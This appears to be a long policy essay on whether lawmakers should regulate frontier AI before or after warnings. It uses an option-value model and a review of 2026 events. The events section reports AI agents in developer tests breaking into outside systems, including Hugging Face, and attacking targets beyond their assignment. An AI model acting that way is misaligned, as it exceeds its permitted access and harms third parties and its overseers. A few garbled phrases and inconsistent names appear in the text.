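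Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Bangkok in October that the toys he buys for his children face more regulation than the "super intelligence" he works on. According to The Standard, he also compared the situation to racing Formula One cars at night when they might have no brakes. Russell likes to say that a San Francisco sandwich shop must comply with more rules than OpenAI. These comparisons don't refute the claim that regulation is premature, because people understand choking and food poisoning far better than loss of control over AI, but they do make the lack of AI law look odd.

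A better argument is that without a statute, frightened officials may still restrict models, and they will improvise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reports that in June 2026 federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A law could at least give companies a published standard and a route of appeal.

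### The risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation itself. Withholding an AI model can also do serious harm, for example if doctors would have used it to find a treatment. Nobody can prove that the delay is safe, so a government that applied the strong form consistently could neither allow the release nor forbid it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice some dangers and overlook those of the alternative. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues against rushing to legislate for new technology, cites the book for a related warning that fear can lead the law in dangerous directions.

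Sunstein's objection has little force against the weak form, since Principle 15 calls for cost-effective measures, which requires weighing costs against benefits. The objection also allows a legislature to place the burden of proof on one industry, as long as legislators first weigh the downsides of delay and don't just appeal to precaution. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes. He thought that when experts can't assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, regulators may reasonably give those outcomes special attention, provided they also consider the costs of the precautions.

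That drawback could be serious. Amodei uses drug regulation as one of his models for AI regulation, yet he writes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process, and he wants regulators to speed it up. A process that took a tenth of that time would still delay an AI model by about nine months, long enough for competitors to overtake it.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

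Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can weigh the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. Their 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, considers three ways to estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Counting how often similar events have happened fails because no past event is similar enough. Calculating the chance from a theory fails because there isn't one. Asking forecasters is unreliable because a good record on ordinary events is little evidence of skill with this one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

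This is a good reason to reject a law that rests only on someone's estimate of extinction risk. Most of the 2026 proposals don't need such an estimate, because they start from abilities that testers can study, such as breaking into well-defended computers. But an evaluator who knows what a model can do must still guess how likely someone is to use it that way before calling the risk "significant".

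The same uncertainty makes the strong form hard to satisfy. If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, no developer can show that it is acceptably low. A strict burden of proof could then block every model with the relevant abilities, however good its safeguards.

### Who would gain

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks also predicted models would wait in long queues for approval, which would handicap the United States against China. Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempted smaller companies or less capable models. Kahn sides with Amodei on this point, noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000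 restaurants even though it regulates them.

Exemptions protect a company only while it is small. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan as a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. How much this burden matters depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds that a well-resourced frontier laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list. Companies that publish their models' weights have another worry, because they can't recall downloaded copies if an agency reverses the release.

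A self-interested proposal can still be good, so it helps to ask whether it would restrain the company that wrote it. Anthropic's framework would let the government stop Anthropic's releases. OpenAI's blueprint would not give CAISI that power over OpenAI's releases, which makes the charge of self-interest harder to dismiss. The Los Angeles Times article *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that the industry welcomes only regulation it has designed, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as favouring a "lighter touch". It also notes that the White House accord, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in September, contains nothing about government oversight.

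### Liability instead of permission

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, doubts that AI needs new regulation, even though OpenAI's agents broke into his company. He says in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026) that officials should enforce and adapt existing cyber laws.

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil explains why that might not be enough. The federal computer-crime statute covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission, and OpenAI's staff did not intend the break-in. To win a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to prove what reasonable care requires in a field where even developers can't verify that a model pursues the goals they intended. OpenAI also holds the relevant evidence.

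Weil, a law professor, wants AI companies to face rules like those for keepers of wild animals, who must pay for the damage their animals do however careful they were. Under this strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, and no test is needed before release. It suits the break-in at Hugging Face but not mass casualties, because the company might not be able to pay for all the damage, and payment couldn't help the people killed.

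Harsh penalties can also discourage candour. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst result would be companies hiding flaws because a report might trigger punishment or a shutdown. Anthropic's framework includes whistleblower protection and penalties for false statements to prevent this. These would help deter lying, but a company could still choose not to look for problems.

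### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution also say that it makes governments regulate harmless things. Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner tested that claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the science policy literature for rules that had been called false alarms and asked experts on regulation for more. They then compared the resulting 88 cases with the current evidence.

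Hansen and Tickner judged only four to be genuine false alarms: rules on saccharin, rules on food irradiation as a danger to consumers, the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the response to a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. Some of the other cases involved real risks. In others, the science was still unsettled, no government had regulated, or the complaint was about a rule that had replaced one risk with another. Hansen and Tickner again counted four in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency.

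This is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. But four out of 88, or about 5 percent, is not the error rate of precautionary rules, because the sample includes only alleged false alarms, and critics may have missed some needless rules. The 84 cases rejected as false alarms don't all show that precaution was right, since many remained unresolved. The reviewers also had to use judgement in sorting the cases, and Tickner is a long-standing advocate of the precautionary principle.

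The review would not have counted AI's best-known false alarm, the fears about GPT-2 that Casado cited. It would have classed them as an unregulated alarm, because no government restricted the model. That is fair to regulators, who did nothing wrong, but it makes the review less useful for predicting what would happen if legislatures began to act on every warning, since they would then act on weaker ones too.

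The review also counts mistakes without weighing how much harm each one did. It treats a needless warning on saccharin the same as the swine flu campaign, which vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came. A mistaken ban on a widely used AI model might do more harm than either.

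## A model of when waiting is the better decision

A mistaken rule does less damage if lawmakers can undo it, and a late rule does less damage if the harm it failed to prevent can be reversed. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, starting with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs is often a reason to restrict an activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Planners who leave the forest standing can still build the road later, but they can't undo cutting it down.

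Economists use the term "option value" for what that flexibility is worth. Suppose that developing a piece of land will be worth 10 next year, and that preserving it will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. A planner who must decide today compares 10 with an average of 8, and develops. A planner who can wait until she knows what preservation is worth gets 16 half the time and 10 the other half, which averages 13. The option value is 3, the difference between 13 and the 10 she would get by deciding today.

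Fisher, one of the theory's originators, restated it two decades later in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). He showed that this option value is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The planner gains from waiting only if new information arrives in the meantime.

### Irreversibility on both sides

In the land example, leaving the forest standing clearly keeps the options open. With AI, both sides can claim that their choice does. Nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them, or bring back the victims of an attack. But a company also can't recover the money it spent complying with a needless rule, and the rule may stay in force for decades.

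Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that irreversible damage favours acting early, while sunk policy costs, such as the cost of filters that a power station has to install, favour waiting. He cites Charles Kolstad's finding that when a policy has no sunk costs, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first. When some of the costs are sunk, uncertainty could favour either acting early or waiting.

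*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which the choice between acting and waiting is finely balanced. A policy costs $2 billion and ends the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares acting now with never acting, gives the policy a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years to see whether the damage rises or falls is worth $0.087 billion more than acting now. If the pollutant breaks down half as fast, acting now is better by $0.162 billion. Acting now is also better, by $0.098 billion, if the pollutant breaks down at the original rate but a government that repeals the policy can recover 90 percent of its cost.

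Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, counts both political inflexibility and sunk costs as reasons to wait, and notes that together they often outweigh irreversible environmental damage. This finding concerns pollution, where damage usually builds up slowly, so it may not apply to a sudden attack. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. It is more useful to ask how much of a loss someone could recover.

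### Acting now or waiting for a warning

A simpler model than Pindyck's is enough for the dispute over AI. A legislature can adopt a rule in the first period, or wait and adopt the same rule in the second period if it receives a warning. Five quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the hazard is real;
- *L*, the loss if it is real and there is no rule;
- *a*, the share of that loss the rule would avert;
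- *C*, the cost of the rule;
- *q*, the chance that, if the hazard is real, a warning comes early enough for lawmakers to adopt the rule before the harm.

The model has no false warnings, and a dollar next period counts as much as a dollar today. There are then three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Total cost of acting now | Total cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard, warning in time | pq | C + (1 − a)L | C + (1 − a)L |
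| Real hazard, no warning in time | p(1 − q) | C + (1 − a)L | L |
| No hazard | 1 − p | C | 0 |

The first row is the same for both choices, so it drops out of the comparison. In the second row, acting early saves *aL* − *C*. In the third, it wastes *C*. Acting now is therefore better when

p(1 − q)(aL − C) > (1 − p)C,

which rearranges to

C(1 − pq) < p(1 − q)aL.

The left side is the spending a legislature can expect to avoid by waiting. The right side is the harm it can expect to suffer because the warning came too late or never came.

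The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real danger. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a hazard is real, that it would cause $100 billion in losses, and that a $1 billion rule would avert half of them. Acting now has an expected cost of $3.5 billion, which includes $1 billion for the rule and $2.5 billion for the harm it fails to stop. Never acting has an expected cost of $5 billion, so the rule is worth having at some point.

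If *q* is 0.8, waiting costs $3.04 billion, which is $0.46 billion less than acting now. If *q* is 0.5, waiting costs about $3.78 billion, which is about $0.28 billion more than acting now. The two choices cost the same when *q* is about 0.61.

That figure is fairly demanding, because evidence must appear in time and lawmakers must then act on it in time. If each step has a three-in-four chance, *q* is only 0.56, and the legislature should act now. The speed of the danger matters as much as the speed of the research. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly finds that in climate policy, waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

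The break-even point also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were $1 trillion and nothing else changed, waiting would be better only if *q* were above 0.96. If the rule averted a tenth of the original $100 billion, it would prevent $0.5 billion of expected harm at a cost of $1 billion, so no value of *q* would justify adopting it before a warning.

### When lawmakers can repeal the rule

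So far a needless rule has wasted its whole cost. Suppose instead that lawmakers repeal it once they learn that there is no hazard, and that only a share *s* of the cost is lost. The left side of the condition becomes

C(p + (1 − p)s − pq).

If *s* is 0.3, the left side at *q* = 0.8 falls from $0.96 billion to about $0.3 billion. The right side is still $0.5 billion, so acting now is the better decision even though a warning would probably come in time. This holds as long as a mistaken rule wastes less than about 52 percent of its cost. A model can't show how often legislatures actually repeal mistaken rules.

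This result holds only if lawmakers repeal the rule on good evidence that the hazard doesn't exist. If they repealed it just because no warning had come, they would remove it in the cases where waiting fails. Acting early would then avert no more harm than waiting, and with these numbers it would cost about $0.29 billion more. An automatic expiry date has the same flaw unless someone reviews the evidence before the rule lapses.

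Pindyck adds that companies that expect a repeal will put off some of their spending on compliance, so a repeal would avoid more of the cost. For an AI rule, this delay could also have a drawback, since a developer that puts off installing a safeguard also puts off the protection.

### What a better warning is worth

A legislature can also try to change *q*. Suppose that a duty to test models and report incidents raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected total cost of waiting then falls by about $0.74 billion, from about $3.78 billion to $3.04 billion. Someone who has decided to wait should support the duty if it costs less than that saving.

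The gain equals *p* times the increase in *q* times (*aL* − *C*), so it shrinks in proportion to *p*, the chance that the hazard is real. But even a sceptic who puts *p* at 1 percent should be willing to spend up to about $150 million on the better warning. Someone who would have acted at *q* = 0.5 gains $0.46 billion by switching to waiting, which is less than the gain to someone who would have waited anyway.

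Reports raise *q* only if somebody acts on them. If lawmakers respond in time to 60 percent of the warnings they receive, more testing cannot raise *q* above 0.6. If no known safeguard works, so that *a* is zero, a warning about the hazard has no value in this model, though in practice it might still prompt people to look for a safeguard.

### What the model leaves out

**Disputed probabilities.** The legislature in the model knows *p*, but real legislators disagree about it and may have no reliable way to estimate it. With the other numbers unchanged, anyone who puts *p* above about 9 percent should want to act now even if *q* is 0.8, and anyone who puts it below about 4 percent should want to wait even if *q* is 0.5. Learning which value of *q* is right would therefore change the minds only of people between those thresholds. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*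 (2023) presents a more elaborate model of pollution, in which decision makers revise their beliefs about its future costs as evidence arrives. Revising beliefs this way helps a single decision maker who is unsure, but legislators who start far apart could still disagree for a long time.

**Several hazards.** A single rule may reduce several hazards while imposing its cost only once. Suppose two independent hazards each have the numbers above, a rule halves the loss from either, and the legislature adopts it after a warning about either. At *q* = 0.8, acting now becomes slightly better than waiting, by about $40 million. Someone who considers one hazard at a time can therefore miss a good case for a rule that covers both.

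People who want to wait often expect to write a better law once they know more. At *q* = 0.5, waiting becomes the better choice if the later rule would avert more than 61 percent of the loss instead of 50 percent, provided that lawmakers couldn't have improved an early rule in the same way. But a later law written in panic might be worse, and if it averted less than about 38 percent of the loss, acting now would be the better choice even at *q* = 0.8. Progress on safeguards is also uncertain, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) centers its analysis of pauses in AI development on uncertainty about how productive safety research will be.

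Companies can change several of these quantities by lobbying. An industry that fights the later rule lowers *q*, and one that comes to like an early rule, perhaps because it keeps out competitors, makes repeal less likely. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) addresses part of this problem by proposing a cap on how fast the technology can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The cap is meant to work however a company learns about its technology, and to give the regulator no reason to abandon it later. But the paper assumes a regulator who cares only about the public's welfare, so its model leaves out lobbying too.

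**Learning that depends on deployment.** In the model, *q* is the same whether or not the legislature acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and note that Arrow and Fisher also assumed it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also let society learn about risks over time, and find that society should adopt a technology like generative AI gradually.

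In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024), the best rate of adoption depends on whether people can stop using AI and on how harms are discovered. In the paper's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI. If people can stop using it when a harm appears, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt it faster, sometimes even for a planner who expects it to do more harm than good. If they can't, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want to adopt a little in order to learn. When researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory, learning gives no reason to speed up.

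Gans was writing mainly about harms like job losses and misinformation, which show up once AI is in use. His argument is much weaker for a biological attack, because the danger could go unnoticed after deployment until an attack happens. People can learn about that danger safely only from tests and near misses.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose model includes both kinds of learning, wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight. They reasoned that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The second reason is better, because a clean record, like the space shuttle Challenger's before its last flight, is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen.

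### The quantities in dispute

Ball's case for waiting rests mostly on a high *q*. Critics who say a rule is badly aimed are claiming a low *a*, and those who fear for start-ups and open models are claiming a high *C*. Prof serious claims a high *s*, because he or she thinks repealing a rule is much easier than rebuilding an industry's systems.

People who would start by regulating demonstrated harms disagree with SB 1047's supporters mainly about *p*. Once a harm is certain, *p* is 1 and the condition reduces to *C* < *aL*, so the legislature only has to ask whether the rule is worth its cost. Casper and colleagues think lawmakers can raise *q* cheaply. Bengio, Hinton and others who want binding safeguards think that *L* could be enormous and that *q* is low, because tests miss dangers and governments move slowly.

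Better science could narrow the disagreement about *p*, *L* and *a*, but it would do less to settle *q* and *s*, which also depend on how quickly legislatures adopt rules and whether they repeal bad ones.

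## Whether warning comes in time for lawmakers to act

In 2024, predictions of how fast lawmakers would respond to a dangerous AI model were mostly guesses. By December 2026, there was evidence to check them against, because models had shown dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and governments had had months to react. Dean Ball's three conditions are a convenient standard for comparison: a sudden leap in ability, models that nobody controls, and policymakers who stay indifferent for 6 to 18 months.

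The change in cybersecurity was fast but came in visible steps. Control failed, though not in the way Ball had pictured. Policymakers clearly cared, yet Congress had still passed no binding law for frontier models.

### How sudden the change was

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for a launch. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

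Ball's condition was a leap from "no ability to cause much harm at all" to damage on the scale of SB 1047's $500 million. OpenAI's ratings don't show such a leap, because a model rated High is not harmless, and the February rating gave observers some warning. But the ratings are a loose measure, since OpenAI assigns them itself and rated the February model High as a precaution. If that model was actually below High, the real change was bigger than one level.

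In September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported results from simulations of two OpenAI models. An early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, attacked systems outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures reflect both ability and inclination, since nobody had asked for the attacks and a model might be capable of one without trying it. They are also weak evidence of how Astra behaves for ordinary customers, who use it with the filters on.

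The first costs the public could see came in November, from defensive work. Outages hit banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributes them to patches for software flaws that AI had found. According to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026), a nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights. Cybersecurity experts thought hurried patching was the likely cause, and the top US intelligence official said there had been no coordinated attack. The disruption may have cost more than $500 million, but it would not have counted under SB 1047 because the damage came from repairs.

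In biology, by contrast, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices and found no significant benefit from mid-2025 language models on the main measure. This is better evidence than the two studies Kapoor and colleagues cited in 2024, which tested whether people could find information but not whether they could use it. The result also fits Ball's view that the practical steps are a large part of what makes a biological weapon hard to build.

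A trial of this size can miss a real effect, though, even one large enough to matter for a weapon that could kill thousands. Suppose 5 percent of novices could complete a difficult procedure without a model and 10 percent could do it with one. A trial that split 153 people evenly would fail to detect that doubling about four times in five.

The trial also shows how long this kind of evidence takes to produce. By the time the results came out in 2026, developers had released newer models, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on those. A tester can run a simulated cyberattack hundreds of times in a week, but a laboratory trial needs recruits, equipment and months of work. Warning is therefore likely to come later in biology than in cybersecurity, even if the danger grows at the same speed.

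### How developers lost control

Ball gave four routes to a loss of control, and the events of 2026 came closest to the one in which a developer supervises its own closed model badly. He had relied on developers to watch their customers. He added in Hyperdimensional that anyone who wants a model's help with an attack must first get around its safeguards, which leaves a pattern the developer can detect.

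The break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test and involved no customer. The test prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, and OpenAI was using a model it had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. METR, which evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

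On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models. They had occurred during tests as far back as April, so the public learned of some of them about three months after they happened. It disclosed a fourth case in September.

Watching customers would have caught none of this, which weakens Ball's reasoning about control, though the limited damage supports him. The law firm Baker Botts noted in November, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that AI had not yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, judging by the incidents developers had disclosed. That could mean the models were still far from being able to cause a catastrophe, or that the agents happened to pick targets where nobody would get hurt.

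Ball had also considered a hostile state or group with its own dangerous model. On 20 November, after President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he gave this as a reason for American companies to keep their lead. He therefore had a motive to stress the threat. If he is right, some dangerous models already exist that no rule on American developers would cover, no matter when Congress adopts it.

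### When the remedy takes years

A different kind of warning came in early December. AI companies had privately told the US government about weaknesses in encryption, the mathematical scrambling that protects messages and stored files. Three federal cybersecurity bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption.

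It's hard to judge how serious the discoveries are. Anthropic had published a theoretical result on encryption days earlier, but a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different one, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, called it "a big deal" and said the details could not yet be made public.

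This seems at first to be strong support for waiting to regulate. Companies found a danger and told the government before anyone is known to have exploited it, and the government passed the warning on. The remedy didn't require a rule on AI developers, because the people who run the vulnerable systems are the ones who have to act.

But upgrading encryption is slow. Officials had been aiming to complete the move to stronger encryption by 2031, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could, and upgrading does not protect files they have already copied. A warning can therefore come before the first successful attack and still be too late for some victims, if the repair takes longer than the attackers need.

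The warning also depended on companies choosing to give it. A company has good reason to report a weakness in encryption that everyone uses, since its own systems are at risk, but less reason to report that its own agents have escaped.

### What governments did

The federal government began to respond soon after Mythos caused alarm. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to give officials up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents this as a sharp change of policy. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) points out that participation was voluntary and that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials nevertheless went beyond the order that month and got some releases delayed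 by asking informally.

Congress was also working on AI bills. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) dates the first version of what became the FRONTIER Act to early June. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

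The US government took several steps on AI within a week at the end of September. It agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said a separate dialogue on AI would meet by November. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. The next day a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

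The accord had no dates for its main commitments until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nobody can fine a company for missing these dates, but the accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, so a court in a negligence case might expect developers to have done what their competitors promised.

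*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It must also advise the president on the risks of AI and of excessive regulation. The charter covers whether the law should require developers to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's advice to the president on this question is due around the middle of February 2027, about seven months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

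On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent was a little more specific about military use, saying both sides agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

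### How long each step took

A law takes effect against a danger only after three delays: people have to notice the danger, lawmakers have to pass the law, and its duties have to start. The table compares the main American measures and the EU's AI Act. Where OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 was the warning, the count starts from that date.

| Measure | Adopted | When it starts to bite |
|---|---|---|
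| White House accord (voluntary) | 29 September 2026, 70 days after the disclosure | First dates on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, after 163 and 194 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Still in committee in late November 2026 | Shutdown rules due 90 days after enactment |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft in December 2026 | Most measures 18 months after enactment |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025, before the 2026 warnings | 1 January 2026, after three months |
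| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, before the 2026 warnings | 1 January 2027, after about a year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2024 | Duties after one year, enforcement powers after two |

California, New York and the EU had all legislated before Mythos and the break-ins, which shows that a law passed before a warning can already be in force when the warning comes. The Commission, for example, could put formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November because the Act had been law for two years. Because these laws came first, they aren't evidence that legislatures respond to warnings of this kind.

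The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, shows how long the last delay can be. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of the three main federal bills but describes time as its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed. But even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its other measures would not begin until July 2028, two years after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in less than a third of that time.

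The bill's long start-up period allows time to hire the government evaluators who would work inside AI companies and to write the safety standards they would apply. Immature measurement science complicates that work, because the evaluators need valid tests. If lawmakers had funded the work in 2024, the start-up period could probably be shorter now.

### Whether the later drafts are better

As introduced, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the break-in that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. This was a discouraging first attempt for supporters of waiting, who expected delay to produce better laws as well as timely ones. California's SB 53 had missed the same incident for a similar reason, but its drafters had written it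 before anyone had seen such an incident.

By December the drafts had improved. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, as well as before release, and would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to outsiders. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, which SB 1047 did not address. This gives some support to Ball's claim that evidence would lead to better-aimed proposals. But the improvement took more than four months, and the proposals can't protect anyone until they become law.

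He had also expected evidence to push the federal government to act, and thought it was better suited to the job than California. That prediction has proved less accurate. There was still no single, comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

The politics have changed, though. In one exit poll of the November midterm elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll doesn't show how many wanted rules on frontier models, since many were angry about data centres near their homes. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,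 Frame and colleagues, 2026). A law still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which would take about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

### Two readings of 2026

Someone who argued for waiting in 2024 can point out that Mythos, the simulated attacks and the break-ins revealed dangerous abilities before anyone used them to cause mass casualties. Officials of both parties took notice, companies that once resisted rules began to ask for them, and the bills now before Congress deal with problems that few people foresaw in 2024. SB 1047 also may well not have prevented the break-in. It would have required OpenAI to write and follow a safety protocol, but OpenAI already had a safety framework.

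Someone who supported SB 1047 can accept all of that and draw the opposite lesson. The warning came, but binding federal law did not follow. The response within months was an order that companies could ignore, an accord that nobody can enforce, and talks. On this reading, Ball asked the wrong question about governments, because alarm does not necessarily make policymakers act sooner.

The second reading fits the record of federal lawmaking better, but nothing yet shows that the delay has caused harm on the scale SB 1047 was meant to address. The first reading is right about the order of events, although one safe year is weak evidence about rare disasters. That evidence is also mostly about cyberattacks, where abilities are easy to detect in tests. There is little evidence for either reading in biology.

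The first reading still depends on lawmakers acting on warnings in time. With the earlier model's illustrative numbers, waiting was better only if the chance of a warning in time to legislate was at least about 61 percent. If the events of 2026 persuade someone that early warning of a dangerous cyber ability is 90 percent likely, lawmakers would still have to act in time on about two of every three such warnings to reach that threshold. Congress has had one clear opportunity so far and has not yet used it. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it gives no reason to assume a high one.

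Ball's 18-month deadline has not passed. It runs until January 2028, counted from the break-in at Hugging Face. If Congress passed a bill in the spring of 2027, that would prove him right about indifference, but most of the bill's duties would take effect in the autumn of 2028 if it copied the SAFE AI Act's timetable.

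## What waiting for proof did in tobacco, chemicals and climate

Congress has had only months to respond to the AI incidents of 2026. In the older disputes over tobacco, industrial chemicals and climate change, people spent decades asking for more proof. Court cases and company archives have since revealed much of what they knew at the time.

Manufactured doubt and a heavy legal burden of proof both delayed regulation in these disputes. *The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting facts and evidence to promote an agenda, often for the benefit of a company or an industry. The burden of proof is so heavy that regulators struggle to meet it even when nobody lies. The two problems need different remedies, because exposing lies does not fix a badly drafted statute.

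People still cite tobacco, chemicals and climate partly because all three hazards turned out to be real. These cases can show the harm done by waiting when a danger exists, but not how often alarms are false, which Hansen and Tickner examined in their review.

### What scientists knew about smoking

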